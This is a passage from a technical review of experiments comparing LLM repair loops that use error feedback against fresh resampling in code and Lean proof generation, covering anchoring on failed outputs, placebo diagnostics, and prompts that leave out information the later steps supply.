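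The token saving probably comes from the stopping rule. The loop stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas the resampling totals appear to include all five samples for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, that is 820 samples at about 280 tokens each. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, and its first samples had passed as often as the loop's, it would have needed 237 to 276 samples, or roughly 67,000 to 78,000 tokens, compared with the loop's 112,000.

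Verma's comparison gave each method the same number of attempts. Fresh resampling did best for models below 7 billion parameters and tied for best at 7 billion, while using 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens.

### Searching for proofs

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains with two recent, inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a test set of 244 competition theorems. The model first writes five proofs of each theorem in a single reply, and Lean checks them. A search then tries to prove the remaining theorems, 69 for Haiku and 95 for Luna.

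The search keeps the beginning of a failed proof if Lean accepts it. The model then receives what is left to prove, the attempts that failed from that point, and Lean's error messages. It writes six possible ways to finish the proof. The search repeats this up to ten times per theorem.

Acharya and colleagues compared the system with three methods that they rebuilt themselves. All of them used the same models, started from the same five proofs and had 600 seconds per theorem:

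- The COPRA-style method writes one proof step at a time, sees which steps failed, and can go back to an earlier point.
- The Reflexion-style method writes six rounds of five complete proofs, with a short reflection on Lean's errors before each round.
- The DSP+-style method writes proof outlines, which automatic tools try to complete. The model sees no feedback from Lean.

The table also includes two reduced versions of VERITAS. Costs are for the search alone.

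| Method | Haiku: theorems proved | Haiku: search cost | Luna: theorems proved | Luna: search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five proofs only | 175 | – | 149 | – |
| DSP+-style | 177 | $1.87 | 153 | $2.69 |
| Reflexion-style | 205 | $2.48 | 186 | $2.85 |
| COPRA-style | 209 | $2.32 | 193 | $3.47 |
| VERITAS, one search step | 204 | $0.24 | 189 | $0.42 |
| VERITAS, failed attempts and errors hidden | 208 | $0.63 | 197 | $1.54 |
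| VERITAS, complete | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |

VERITAS proved the most theorems at the lowest cost of the four search methods, although its lead over the COPRA-style method with Haiku is small enough to be noise. The first five proofs cost $0.67 with Haiku, and the search more than doubled that. Acharya and colleagues didn't test spending the same extra money on more fresh proofs, so the rise from 175 to 212 theorems combines the effects of feedback and further attempts. The DSP+-style method made more attempts without feedback and gained very little, but it writes a different kind of proof.

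When the system hid the failed attempts and Lean's messages from the model, it proved four fewer theorems with Haiku and five fewer with Luna, though the difference with Luna could be chance. Continuing after the first search step added 8 theorems with Haiku and 13 with Luna. So most of the search's gain remained when the model couldn't read the errors. But that version still used Lean's output, since it continued from proof fragments that Lean had accepted. In the complete system, automatic tools also proved 10 theorems with Haiku and 17 with Luna by repairing the first five proofs, before the search called the model again.

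### Refining one candidate or exploring others

Anchoring keeps a retry close to the failed output, while a fresh sample may take a different approach. This helps if the output is nearly right, but wastes the retry if the whole idea is wrong. Independent answers can have an advantage even without a verifier. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models did better on 30 competition mathematics questions when they combined independent solutions than when they answered repeatedly with earlier answers in view.

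A system can both repair earlier programs and write new ones. Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next. Each program written so far is a machine, and repairing it is a play. The machines also include an empty program, and repairing that one means writing a new program from scratch.

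Their algorithm, REx, draws a random score for each program from the distribution

Beta(1 + C × h, 1 + C × (1 − h) + N),

where h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and C controls how much weight the test results get. REx repairs the program with the highest score, tests the result, adds it to the list and repeats. The empty program has no test results, so its scores come from Beta(1, 1 + N).

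With C = 20, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with an average score of 17/22, or 0.77. After 20 failed repairs, the average is 17/42, or 0.40. A program that passes no tests starts at 1/22, about 0.05, while the empty program still averages 0.14 after five fresh attempts. REx will therefore usually start again before it tries to repair a program that fails every test. Because the scores are random, REx still occasionally picks a low-ranked program. The scores greatly overestimate the chance of success, but REx uses them only to rank the options.

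Tang and colleagues tested REx on competition programming, visual puzzles and software verification. It typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer model calls than simpler schedules, but it solved only modestly more problems in the end and saved no calls on introductory programming tasks. The simpler schedules also repaired programs, so the comparison mainly tests how to divide a budget between repairs and new programs. The budget is measured in calls rather than tokens, but this matters less than usual because each repair prompt contains one program and one failing case instead of a growing history.

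*Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes two later search methods. AB-MCTS also adjusts how widely and deeply it searches, and BG-MCTS takes the remaining budget into account. The paper adds a third method, CodeTriage, which learns from the content of a proposed edit whether to pursue it.

Few studies compare feedback with resampling on frontier models at equal budgets, and the best of them measure the budget in model calls. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and other models on writing programs with Lean proofs of correctness. Each attempt allowed up to 32 turns of feedback from Lean, and a fixed number of calls could be spent on one long attempt or several shorter ones. Attempts of about 6 to 16 turns gave the best results. Single-turn attempts would have been resampling from scratch, so feedback clearly helped, but so did abandoning an attempt and starting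 another. On one of the two benchmarks, a second attempt became worthwhile for GPT-5 at about 22 calls. Later turns have longer prompts, so a token budget would probably favor shorter attempts.

In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 also benefited from earlier results when it proposed and tested ideas for a research task based on nanoGPT, a small language model. After the first batch of 80 ideas, a search that built on previous results did better than the same number of independent ideas, up to a total of 240. The system ranks ideas by performance instead of accepting or rejecting them, so even an unsuccessful batch shows which directions are more promising.

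### Which failures and models favor feedback

How well feedback works depends heavily on the type of failure. Arimbur's loop did worst on wrong answers, and Arimbur suggests drawing new samples for those instead. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested whether better feedback could change that advice.

The experiment used tasks on which an ordinary repair loop had used up five retries and still produced a wrong answer. Four Qwen2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, then had up to six more generations per task. In one condition, all six were fresh samples. In the other, the model started again and, after a wrong answer on a visible test, received its program annotated with an execution trace, a record of the values each variable had taken during the failed run.

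| Benchmark | Tasks, all four models | Solved by fresh samples | Solved with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) |

Traces helped on BigCodeBench, whose tasks mostly involve practical library use. Fresh samples did better on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, although the difference could be chance. (The paper's text gives 26.7% for traces on BigCodeBench, but the counts for the four models add up to 299.)

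Traces gave almost no gain on LiveCodeBench, even on the visible tests. The limited feedback from hidden tests, where the model may learn only that one failed, therefore doesn't fully explain the result. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that competition programs more often fail because the model chose the wrong algorithm or misread the problem. A trace of such a program shows it correctly carrying out the wrong plan. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't classify the failures to check it.

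Feedback helped larger models more. On BigCodeBench, fresh samples solved 26% of the remaining tasks with the 7-billion-parameter model but only 16% with the largest, while retries with traces solved 29% and 27%. The tasks a larger model still fails are harder, and another sample often repeats the same mistake.

Feedback that makes each call ρ times as long saves tokens only if it reduces the number of calls by at least 1 − 1/ρ. For example, if calls are 15% longer, the loop must use at least 13% fewer of them. Compared with the ordinary repair loop, traces saved tokens on BigCodeBench and HumanEval but not on LiveCodeBench. Fresh samples used the shortest prompts.

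Which method to use depends on more than model size. *DualityCert* (2026) gave two models eleven attempts each to repair false claims in quantum field theory. A sequence of feedback strategies did 10.3 points worse than fresh resampling with DeepSeek-chat and 14.7 points better with Qwen-plus. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), where models write plans for systems that face uncertain outcomes, feedback beat independent restarts by about 14 points with the same limits on attempts.

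Feedback can also beat fresh resampling when every prompt token counts toward the budget. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write programs for a simulated robot arm. They started from 252 failed programs and allowed five retries. With feedback, the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one, guided by short instructions for the type of failure, such as grasping the object before lifting it. This approach succeeded in 85.3% of cases, against 68.3% for fresh resampling. It was still about 15 points ahead when both methods had 5,000 total tokens. When the prompt included the failed program and asked for an edit, only 21.4% of cases succeeded.

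The instructions could also do harm. On a task that required the robot to grip a nut by its rim, advice to grasp objects at the center reduced the success rate from 97.5% to 82.5%. On the original 252 failures, instructions taken from a different type of failure worked as well as the matching ones, with a success rate of 86.1%. The extra text clearly helped the model, but there is no sign that it had to address the actual failure.

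## Which part of the retry prompt changes the result?

The success of mismatched instructions in the robot-arm experiment suggests that a loop can help in ways other than telling the model what went wrong. A retry prompt has several parts, and comparing the whole loop with fresh resampling can't separate their effects, so some researchers have changed one part at a time on the same tasks. They mostly find that showing a model its failed output makes success less likely, and that an accurate diagnostic can make up some or all of the loss.

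### Six versions of one prompt

Suppose `second_largest` has just failed on the list `[4, 9, 9]`. A full experiment would compare six versions of the next prompt, which researchers call arms:

| Arm | What the prompt adds to the task description |
|---|---|
| Fresh resampling | Nothing |
| Instruction only | "Write a correct, complete function" |
| Failed output | The instruction and `return sorted(nums)[-2]` |
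| Failed output and placebo | The same, with "Check that the function meets all requirements" |
| Failed output and true diagnostic | The instruction, the failed line, and "Input `[4, 9, 9]`, expected 4, got 9" |
| Diagnostic alone | The instruction and the diagnostic, without the failed line |

Each difference between two arms measures something else:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
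|---|---|
| Instruction only, minus fresh resampling | The effect of the wording |
| Failed output, minus instruction only | The effect of seeing the failed output |
| Placebo, minus failed output | The effect of any text that looks like feedback |
| True diagnostic, minus placebo | The value of the information, when the model can see what it refers to |
| Diagnostic alone, minus instruction only | The effect of the diagnostic when the model can't see the failed output |
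| True diagnostic with failed output, minus fresh resampling | Whether the loop is worth running |

The value of the whole loop is the sum of the effects of the wording, the failed output, the feedback-like text and the information. A diagnostic can therefore be useful even when the loop gains nothing overall, because the other effects can cancel its benefit.

A good placebo is hard to make. A bare notice that the program was wrong is much shorter than a real diagnostic. General reminders can have the right length and layout, but they don't look like an error message. An error message from another task does look real, but it may mislead the model, which would make the true message seem more valuable than it is. The studies below use different placebos, which is one reason their results differ.

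### Anchoring in small code models

Verma compared fresh resampling with three conditions that showed the model its failed program. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks with extra tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of tasks by fresh resampling after up to eight retries. With the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong, the model solved 68.8%. It also solved 68.8% when the failing input, the expected value and the observed value replaced the notice.

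The 3-billion-parameter model solved 77.8% of the 378 tasks by fresh resampling, 70.9% with the notice and 73.5% with the real test feedback. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 82.0%, 80.2% and 81.0%, too close to distinguish. The real feedback was never statistically significantly better than the notice, but with this few tasks the experiment could easily have missed a true advantage of two or three points.

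Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt contained the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, depending on the model and the arm. Under fresh resampling the range was 2% to 14%.

Long prompts might also distract small models. To check this, Verma put two correct programs for other tasks into the prompt and found no detectable effect. The test doesn't rule out distraction, since correct examples could also help a little and offset it. Asking the model to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting cut near-identical retries by roughly a third. Of the three arms that showed the failed program, the diagnosis arm did best at 3 and 7 billion parameters, but all three tied at 1.5 billion.

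Anchoring should do less harm when the first attempt is better, because the program the model reuses has less wrong with it. Across six configurations, Verma found a correlation of 0.96 between first-attempt success and the size of the loss. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Loss with failed program and notice, in points | Loss as a share of tasks that failed at first |
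|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, compressed | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, compressed | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

Much of the correlation is arithmetic. Only tasks that fail at first are retried, so a model that fails 80% of tasks can lose far more than one that fails 29%. As a share of the failed tasks, the weakest model loses about as much as models that start with almost three times its success rate, and only the two strongest models lose less. Verma's explanation may still be right, but the evidence for it comes mainly from those two models.

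Every arm that showed the failed program also stated that the program was wrong. Verma had no arm with that statement alone, so the statement could have caused some of the harm.

### Tasks that eight samples had not solved

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the effect of the retry prompt's wording from the effect of including the failed program. The experiment used three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-task pairs in which the model had already failed the task's visible tests in eight samples. Each arm then got four new attempts. A program counted as a success only if it passed the visible tests and a second set that never appeared in any prompt.

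The true diagnostic listed up to six failing tests with their expected results. The placebo arm used the same failed program and the same number of bullet points, but its bullets were general reminders about requirements.

| Prompt | Pairs solved, of 290 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh resampling | 26 | |
| Instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 | −3 |
| Instruction and failed program | 8 | −15 |
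| Instruction, failed program and placebo | 11 | +3 |
| Instruction, failed program and true diagnostic | 26 | +15 |

The two changes of three pairs could be chance, but the two changes of 15 pairs are unlikely to be. Including the failed program in the prompt lowered the acceptance rate, and adding the failing tests raised it back to the rate for fresh resampling, though the exact match is a coincidence.

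The two tied arms solved only six of the same pairs, and each solved 20 that the other didn't. Two runs of fresh resampling would also solve different pairs when each pair has such a small chance of success, so this difference doesn't show that the two methods suit different tasks.

The evidence that the true diagnostic works better than the placebo is weaker than it looks in the table. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, one pair was solved only with the true diagnostic and three only with the placebo. In the main experiment, the true diagnostic solved ten more pairs than fresh resampling where an earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, and eight fewer where the earlier program had passed none. İşcan then ran a follow-up on 69 pairs of the first kind. The true diagnostic solved only six more of them than resampling, which could be chance, and one more than the placebo.

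İşcan's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the failed program from the effect of a longer prompt. The prompts with a failed program averaged about 1,290 characters, compared with 478 for the instruction alone, and the models may have performed worse simply because there was more text.

### The same failed proof in every arm

Li and Li controlled for prompt length by showing the model a failed proof of a different theorem. They tested two models on competition problems in Lean: Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its reasoning mode switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist. They kept 167 hard problems for Qwen and 137 of those for DeepSeek-Prover. For each model and problem, they chose one of the model's own failed proofs and used it in every arm to keep the mistake constant. The model made four independent attempts at each problem in each arm.

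Both kinds of false diagnostic were Lean error messages from other problems. One came from a randomly chosen problem, and the other matched the true message in general error type and approximate length. Every row from the third down includes both the instruction and a notice that an earlier proof had failed.

| Prompt contains | Qwen: solved, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover: solved, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
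| Theorem only | 15 | 29 |
| Instruction | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Own failed proof, true diagnostic | 40 | 12 |
| Own failed proof, random wrong diagnostic | 26 | 16 |
| Own failed proof, matched wrong diagnostic | 27 | 12 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |
| True diagnostic alone | 41 | 30 |
| Random wrong diagnostic alone | 39 | 32 |
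| Matched wrong diagnostic alone | 47 | 32 |

Thirty problems count as failures in every row because their statements don't compile with the current version of Lean's library. Without them, the differences would be about a fifth larger.

The most effective addition for Qwen was the sentence "Produce a correct, complete proof," which tripled the number of solved problems. It also made the typical reply almost four times as long, perhaps because Qwen worked through the problem before settling on a proof. If Li and Li had used the original prompt as their baseline, the full loop would have appeared to raise the count from 15 to 40, even though fresh attempts with the extra sentence solved 45.

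Other changes in wording had erratic effects. The failure notice led to 46 solved problems without the instruction but only 33 with it. Putting random words before the instruction led to between 42 and 49. A gap of a dozen problems between two differently worded prompts is therefore weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

Compared with the instruction and notice, the failed proof cut the count from 33 to 18 for Qwen and from 35 to 14 for DeepSeek-Prover. A failed proof of another theorem caused no detectable drop, so the loss evidently depends on seeing the model's own attempt at the same theorem, not just a long prompt full of broken Lean. Qwen copied its own attempt exactly in 16.6% of its replies, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When the prompt showed another theorem's proof, they reproduced their own earlier attempts in only 0.6% and 1.6% of replies.

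Adding the true diagnostic to the failed proof raised Qwen's count from 18 to 40. Wrong diagnostics raised it only to 26 or 27, so at least part of the recovery depended on having the right message. The recovery also depended on the instruction. Without it, the true diagnostic raised the count only from 23 to 28.

When the prompt left out the failed proof, true diagnostics did no better than random ones. Li and Li repeated the comparison with 16 attempts per problem. The estimated success rate within four attempts was 22.5% with true diagnostics and 20.8% with random ones, still too close to tell apart.

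### Obsolete syntax and renamed theorems

Most of Qwen's recovery came from correcting Lean 3 syntax, which the Lean 4 checker rejects. Qwen had used this older syntax in 50 of its 167 failed proofs, and in 48 of those the error message pointed to `begin`, a Lean 3 keyword.

| Prompt contains | Lean 3 proofs: solved, of 50 | Other proofs: solved, of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 31 | 14 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 21 | 12 |
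| Own failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Own failed proof, matched wrong diagnostic | 15 | 12 |
| Own failed proof, true diagnostic | 25 | 15 |

With a Lean 3 proof in the prompt, 73.5% of Qwen's replies contained `begin`, compared with 32.5% when the prompt had only the instruction and notice. The old proof made Qwen more likely to use the old syntax, and the error message countered that effect. Qwen solved 31 of the 50 problems when the prompt included neither the proof nor the message, so many of them were not especially hard for it.

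On the other 117 problems, the changes were small enough to be due to chance, but Qwen solved so few of them in any arm that a real effect would have been hard to detect. Li and Li chose this split after the main experiment, and their failed proofs contain more Lean 3 than Qwen's current failures on the same problems. The jump from 18 to 40 is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical error message helps.

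The true diagnostic did not help DeepSeek-Prover. One possible reason is that Lean's library has changed since the model's training. In 18 of its failed proofs, the message reported an unknown name, such as `div_le_iff`, that was valid in the 2024 library but that the maintainers have since renamed. The message does not give the new name. Models had the same difficulty with invalid settings in the Terraform study. But this can explain only part of the result, since it affects 18 of 137 problems. A simpler reason is that DeepSeek-Prover still copied its failed proof exactly in more than half of its replies with the true diagnostic in the prompt.

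### Sixty-four attempts

A single retry from a fixed failure might not show what happens in a long loop. Li and Li therefore ran loops of up to 64 attempts on 11 hard problems for each model, ten times per problem in each arm. They added failed attempts to the prompt and dropped the oldest when the prompt grew too long. Late in a run, Qwen's prompt typically contained its last seven failed proofs with their diagnostics.

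| History in the prompt | Qwen: runs solved | DeepSeek-Prover: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, instruction only | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs, true diagnostics | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs, matched wrong diagnostics | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| True diagnostics alone | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Matched wrong diagnostics alone | 57.3% | 81.8% |

True diagnostics roughly doubled Qwen's success when the history included failed proofs. Fewer than 1% of those failures involved obsolete Lean 3 syntax, so the benefit extends beyond fixing that syntax. This result is better evidence for the value of diagnostics than the single-retry result.

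Qwen's loop still finished 18 points behind fresh attempts. With only 11 problems, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 42 points behind to 5 points ahead, so the two methods might be about equal. DeepSeek-Prover's loop was 51 points behind, far too large a gap to be due to chance.

Anchoring persisted throughout the run. When its history contained failed proofs, Qwen exactly repeated an earlier proof in 74% of attempts. True diagnostics lowered this to 66%. When the history contained only diagnostics, Qwen almost never repeated itself.

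DeepSeek-Prover did better with wrong diagnostics alone than with true ones. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur about 6% of the time (exact test), so it is probably not worth explaining.

### A useful diagnostic in a loop that gains nothing

The three studies' results are mostly consistent when placed side by side, although their findings on the diagnostic seem to disagree. Verma found that it had no value, İşcan found that it helped enough to cancel the harm, and Li and Li found that it helped one model but not the other. The first column shows fresh resampling for Verma and İşcan, and instruction only for Li and Li.

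| Study and model | No failed output | Failed output | With placebo or matched wrong diagnostic | With true diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, 1.5B | 74.9% | – | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Verma, 3B | 77.8% | – | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Verma, 7B | 82.0% | – | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| İşcan, 0.5B to 1.5B | 9.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Li and Li, Qwen3.6-27B | 26.9% | 10.8% | 16.2% | 24.0% |
| Li and Li, DeepSeek-Prover 7B | 24.8% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

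Including the failed output in the prompt lowers the success rate in every row, although the drop for Verma's largest model is small enough to be due to chance. Adding the true diagnostic recovers between none and all of the drop, but never raises the success rate above the one in the first column.

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about feedback because they make different comparisons. When the prompts in both arms include the failed proof, adding the diagnostic more than doubles Qwen's success rate. The same diagnostic appears worthless when the comparison arm starts afresh. The first comparison tests whether the diagnostic helps repair a given proof, and the second tests whether the next attempt should be a repair or a fresh start.

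Leaving out the failed output is probably the right remedy for these models, but it makes diagnostics less useful. A model can do little with an error on line 12 if line 12 isn't in the prompt. Diagnostics alone gave Li and Li's models no advantage over the instruction, and İşcan's models solved 15 pairs with only the failing tests, compared with 26 by fresh resampling. The instructions in the robot-arm experiment avoided this problem because they were general advice that made sense without the failed program.

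It is less certain that copying causes the harm. Li and Li measured how closely Qwen's new proofs resembled the failed one. The true diagnostic reduced exact copies, but near-copies stayed as common, even though Qwen solved more than twice as many problems. So a model can keep most of a failed proof and still succeed if it changes the right part. Anchoring is probably most harmful when nothing in the prompt points to that part, or when no small edit would be enough.

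### Runtime values, test inputs and room layouts

A more informative diagnostic might do better. Adnan and Kuhn give a theoretical reason to expect this from execution traces. Let L be the faulty line, b the pass-or-fail verdict on a given test, y the value the program returned, and τ the full trace of its variables. Then

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ),

where I(L; o) is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing o reduces uncertainty about L. A verdict carries at most one bit. Finding the faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes five. The trace determines the returned value, which in turn determines the verdict, so each step can lose information about the fault but can't add any.

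The inequality limits what a model could learn from each kind of feedback, but a real model may learn much less. On BigCodeBench, a trace of one failing test led to 299 repairs, while traces of all the failing tests led to 261.

Traces also weakened anchoring. In the ordinary repair loop, which already showed expected and actual values, 28% of retries on BigCodeBench returned the previous program unchanged. Adding one trace reduced this to 8% and raised the share of retries that passed more tests than the previous attempt from 13% to 17%.

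This is the best evidence here that feedback next to a failed program can beat fresh resampling. Both methods began with an ordinary first attempt that solved about 95 tasks, so the advantage of 299 repairs to 227 understates the effect of the traces. Later attempts with traces made roughly 200 repairs, compared with roughly 130 for later fresh samples. But Adnan and Kuhn had no placebo, and comments scattered through the program could discourage the model from copying it, regardless of the values they contain. Annotating the same program with values from an unrelated run would test this.

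Feedback loops can also generate tests. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen models write test inputs to expose faulty programs. In each of two later rounds, the model saw its earlier inputs, the ID numbers of the faulty programs each input had caught, and the ID numbers of those not yet caught. The placebo feedback kept the same number of catches but assigned them to the wrong inputs.

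The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of other faulty programs that the tests caught. Before measuring this share, the researchers discarded tests on which known good programs disagreed.

| Model and task set | Placebo loop, minus fresh resampling | Real feedback, minus placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 114 tasks | −6.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 114 tasks | +3.2 | −0.5 |
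| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 138 other tasks | −11.4 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 138 other tasks | +4.5 | +0.3 |

The loop hurt the weaker model and helped the stronger one, and it made little difference whether the feedback was true. The gain of 2.0 points disappeared when Liang and colleagues compared equal numbers of usable tests. They attribute the weaker model's losses partly to replies in the wrong format. Seeing earlier outputs may have helped the stronger model avoid repeating itself, which matters because a good set of tests needs variety.

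The feedback in this experiment also contained little information. A model might learn that its second input caught program 7, for example, without seeing program 7. The small effect of true feedback is therefore stronger evidence about feedback that identifies programs only by number than about diagnostics in general.

In a study of room layouts, detailed feedback made a much larger difference. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, had a model furnish 3D rooms from a written description and allowed up to ten rounds. With either type of feedback, the retry prompt included the last rejected layout. Pass-or-fail feedback added only that the layout had failed, while detailed feedback also listed the reasons. Over five tasks with 25 layouts each, a human evaluator accepted 23.4% of the final layouts without any feedback or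 retries, 65.6% with pass-or-fail feedback, and 89.6% with detailed feedback. The average number of rounds was 6.4 with pass-or-fail feedback and 2.2 with detailed feedback.

Zhang and colleagues did not test fresh resampling, but the base rates for the five tasks allow a rough estimate. With a perfect verifier and up to ten independent attempts, fresh resampling would produce an acceptable layout about 90% of the time and take about 4.2 attempts. So detailed feedback probably saved rounds without improving the final success rate. Pass-or-fail feedback took more attempts than this estimate, which is consistent with the rejected layout anchoring the model.

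Mistakes by the real verifier complicate this comparison. On one task, every run of the pass-or-fail loop reached the 10-round limit, yet the human evaluator accepted all 25 layouts, so the verifier had probably been rejecting good ones. With detailed feedback on the same task, the evaluator accepted only 84%.

The reasons in the detailed feedback may also have included requirements missing from the description. The verifier came from a model that had seen about ten layouts with a user's verdicts, sometimes with notes on what was wrong. A description might ask for matching nightstands without saying that they belong at the head of the bed.

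### Larger models

No placebo or wrong-diagnostic experiment described here used a model larger than Qwen3.6-27B, and that model had its reasoning mode off. İşcan's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, Verma's had 7 billion, and Liang and colleagues' had 9 billion. Adnan and Kuhn tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and compared traces with fresh resampling, but they did not include a placebo. None of these controls was run on a frontier model or on one that reasons at length before it answers.

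The available results are mixed. Verma's loss from anchoring had almost vanished at 7 billion parameters, but Qwen3.6, with nearly four times as many, suffered a large loss on hard proofs. How hard the task is for the model may matter more than the model's size. If so, stronger models would handle their failed outputs well on routine tasks but still get stuck on tasks near the limit of their ability, which take up most of a loop's later rounds.

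## When does a gain come from information missing from the first prompt?

A retry prompt can raise the acceptance rate by stating a requirement that the first prompt left out, so that in round 1 the model no longer has to guess it. On an acceptance curve, this gain looks the same as one from the model correcting its mistakes.

Information missing from the first prompt can greatly increase the gain from a retry. The description of `second_largest` doesn't specify whether a repeated value counts twice. Suppose the model counts it twice in 70% of its programs, and 90% of its programs are correct for the interpretation they use. It then passes in round 0 only 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of the time. The diagnostic shows that repeated values count once, the model passes in 90% of the remaining cases, and the cumulative rate reaches 93%. If the first prompt had included "count repeated values once", the rate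 would have been 90% in round 0 and 99% in round 1. The gain from the retry falls from 66 points to 9, although the model programs equally well in both runs and doesn't need to examine its failed program in either.

Researchers can test whether a gain comes from missing information by adding that information to the first prompt and running the loop again. They measure the acceptance rate before and after retries with both the original prompt and the complete one. The difference between the two rates before retries is how much the omission lowered acceptance on the first attempt. If retries still raise acceptance with the complete prompt, that gain needs another explanation.

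### A missing instruction in Self-Refine

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear demonstration that a gain can come from information missing from the first prompt. The paper is better known for its negative results on models that review their own reasoning without outside feedback, but it also reruns a writing task from Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine. The model receives 20 to 30 words, such as "snow", "piano" and "priest", and is scored on the percentage that appear in its text.

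The original first prompt listed the words and gave ten examples, but it did not require the text to include every word. The later prompts contained a question about which words were missing. Huang and colleagues wrote a new first prompt with the instruction "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts".

| First prompt | First output (one call) | After self-correction (seven calls) |
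|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun with GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Complete, with GPT-3.5 | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One call with the complete prompt beat seven calls with the original prompt by about 21 points. Self-correction then made the better text worse.

The word "all" may not account for the whole rise. The new prompt also drops the examples, which showed single sentences, and asks for a paragraph, which has more room for 30 words. The later drop could have a similar cause, since the revision prompts still referred to a "sentence" and may have led the model to shorten its text. But these differences don't make the original result more convincing, because the first prompt could have asked for a paragraph too.

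Huang and colleagues conclude that researchers should put equal effort into the first prompt and the feedback prompts. Kamoi and colleagues make this a formal requirement. To show that a model can correct its outputs, an experiment must start from the "best-possible initial responses", which the model produces with all the information available to the later steps. By this standard, an experiment that searches the web only when checking an answer is unfair, because the system could have searched before writing it. An experiment is also unfair if it counts the removal of toxic language as correction when the first prompt never asked for harmless text.

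In Self-Refine's dialogue task, the first prompt listed the desired traits of a reply, but under "interesting" and "engaging" it described the reply as "not interesting" and "not very engaging". GPT-4's large gain on this task probably came in part from removing those descriptions. In another task, turning positive reviews into very negative ones, the first prompt's examples included rewrites that only toned down the praise. The examples in the refinement prompt all aimed for very negative reviews.

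### One coding tool, with and without the tests

Kiecker and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. They ran the tool from *OpenCodeInterpreter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) on two versions of MBPP with the same three models. One version included the tests in the first prompt. The other gave only the description, and the model learned about the tests from the feedback. The table shows the average increase in the completion rate at each retry, relative to the previous step.

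| Retry | Tests in the first prompt | Tests only in the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 871.4% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

An increase of 871% multiplies the completion rate by almost ten, so at least one model must have solved at most about 10% of the problems at first. By the fourth retry, neither version gained more than 1% per step. Random variation is very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

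The low start is probably due to missing function names. The original MBPP descriptions don't include function signatures, and *MultiPL-E* (2022), which adapts the problems to other programming languages, had to infer them from the tests. A model that doesn't see the tests has to guess the function's name, and an otherwise correct program fails if the guess is wrong. The first error message can include the right name, and the model then only has to rename the function.

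Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, introduced MBPP and measured how much tests help a model that already has the function name. With 80 samples for each of 500 problems, their largest model solved 43.2% of the problems with only the function name, 55.2% with one test in the prompt, and 58.4% with all three. All three tests together raised the share solved by about a third, far less than tenfold. Most of the gain came from the first test, which shows how to call the function and what kind of value it should return. The model is much older than the ones Kiecker and colleagues used, so this is only a rough guide.

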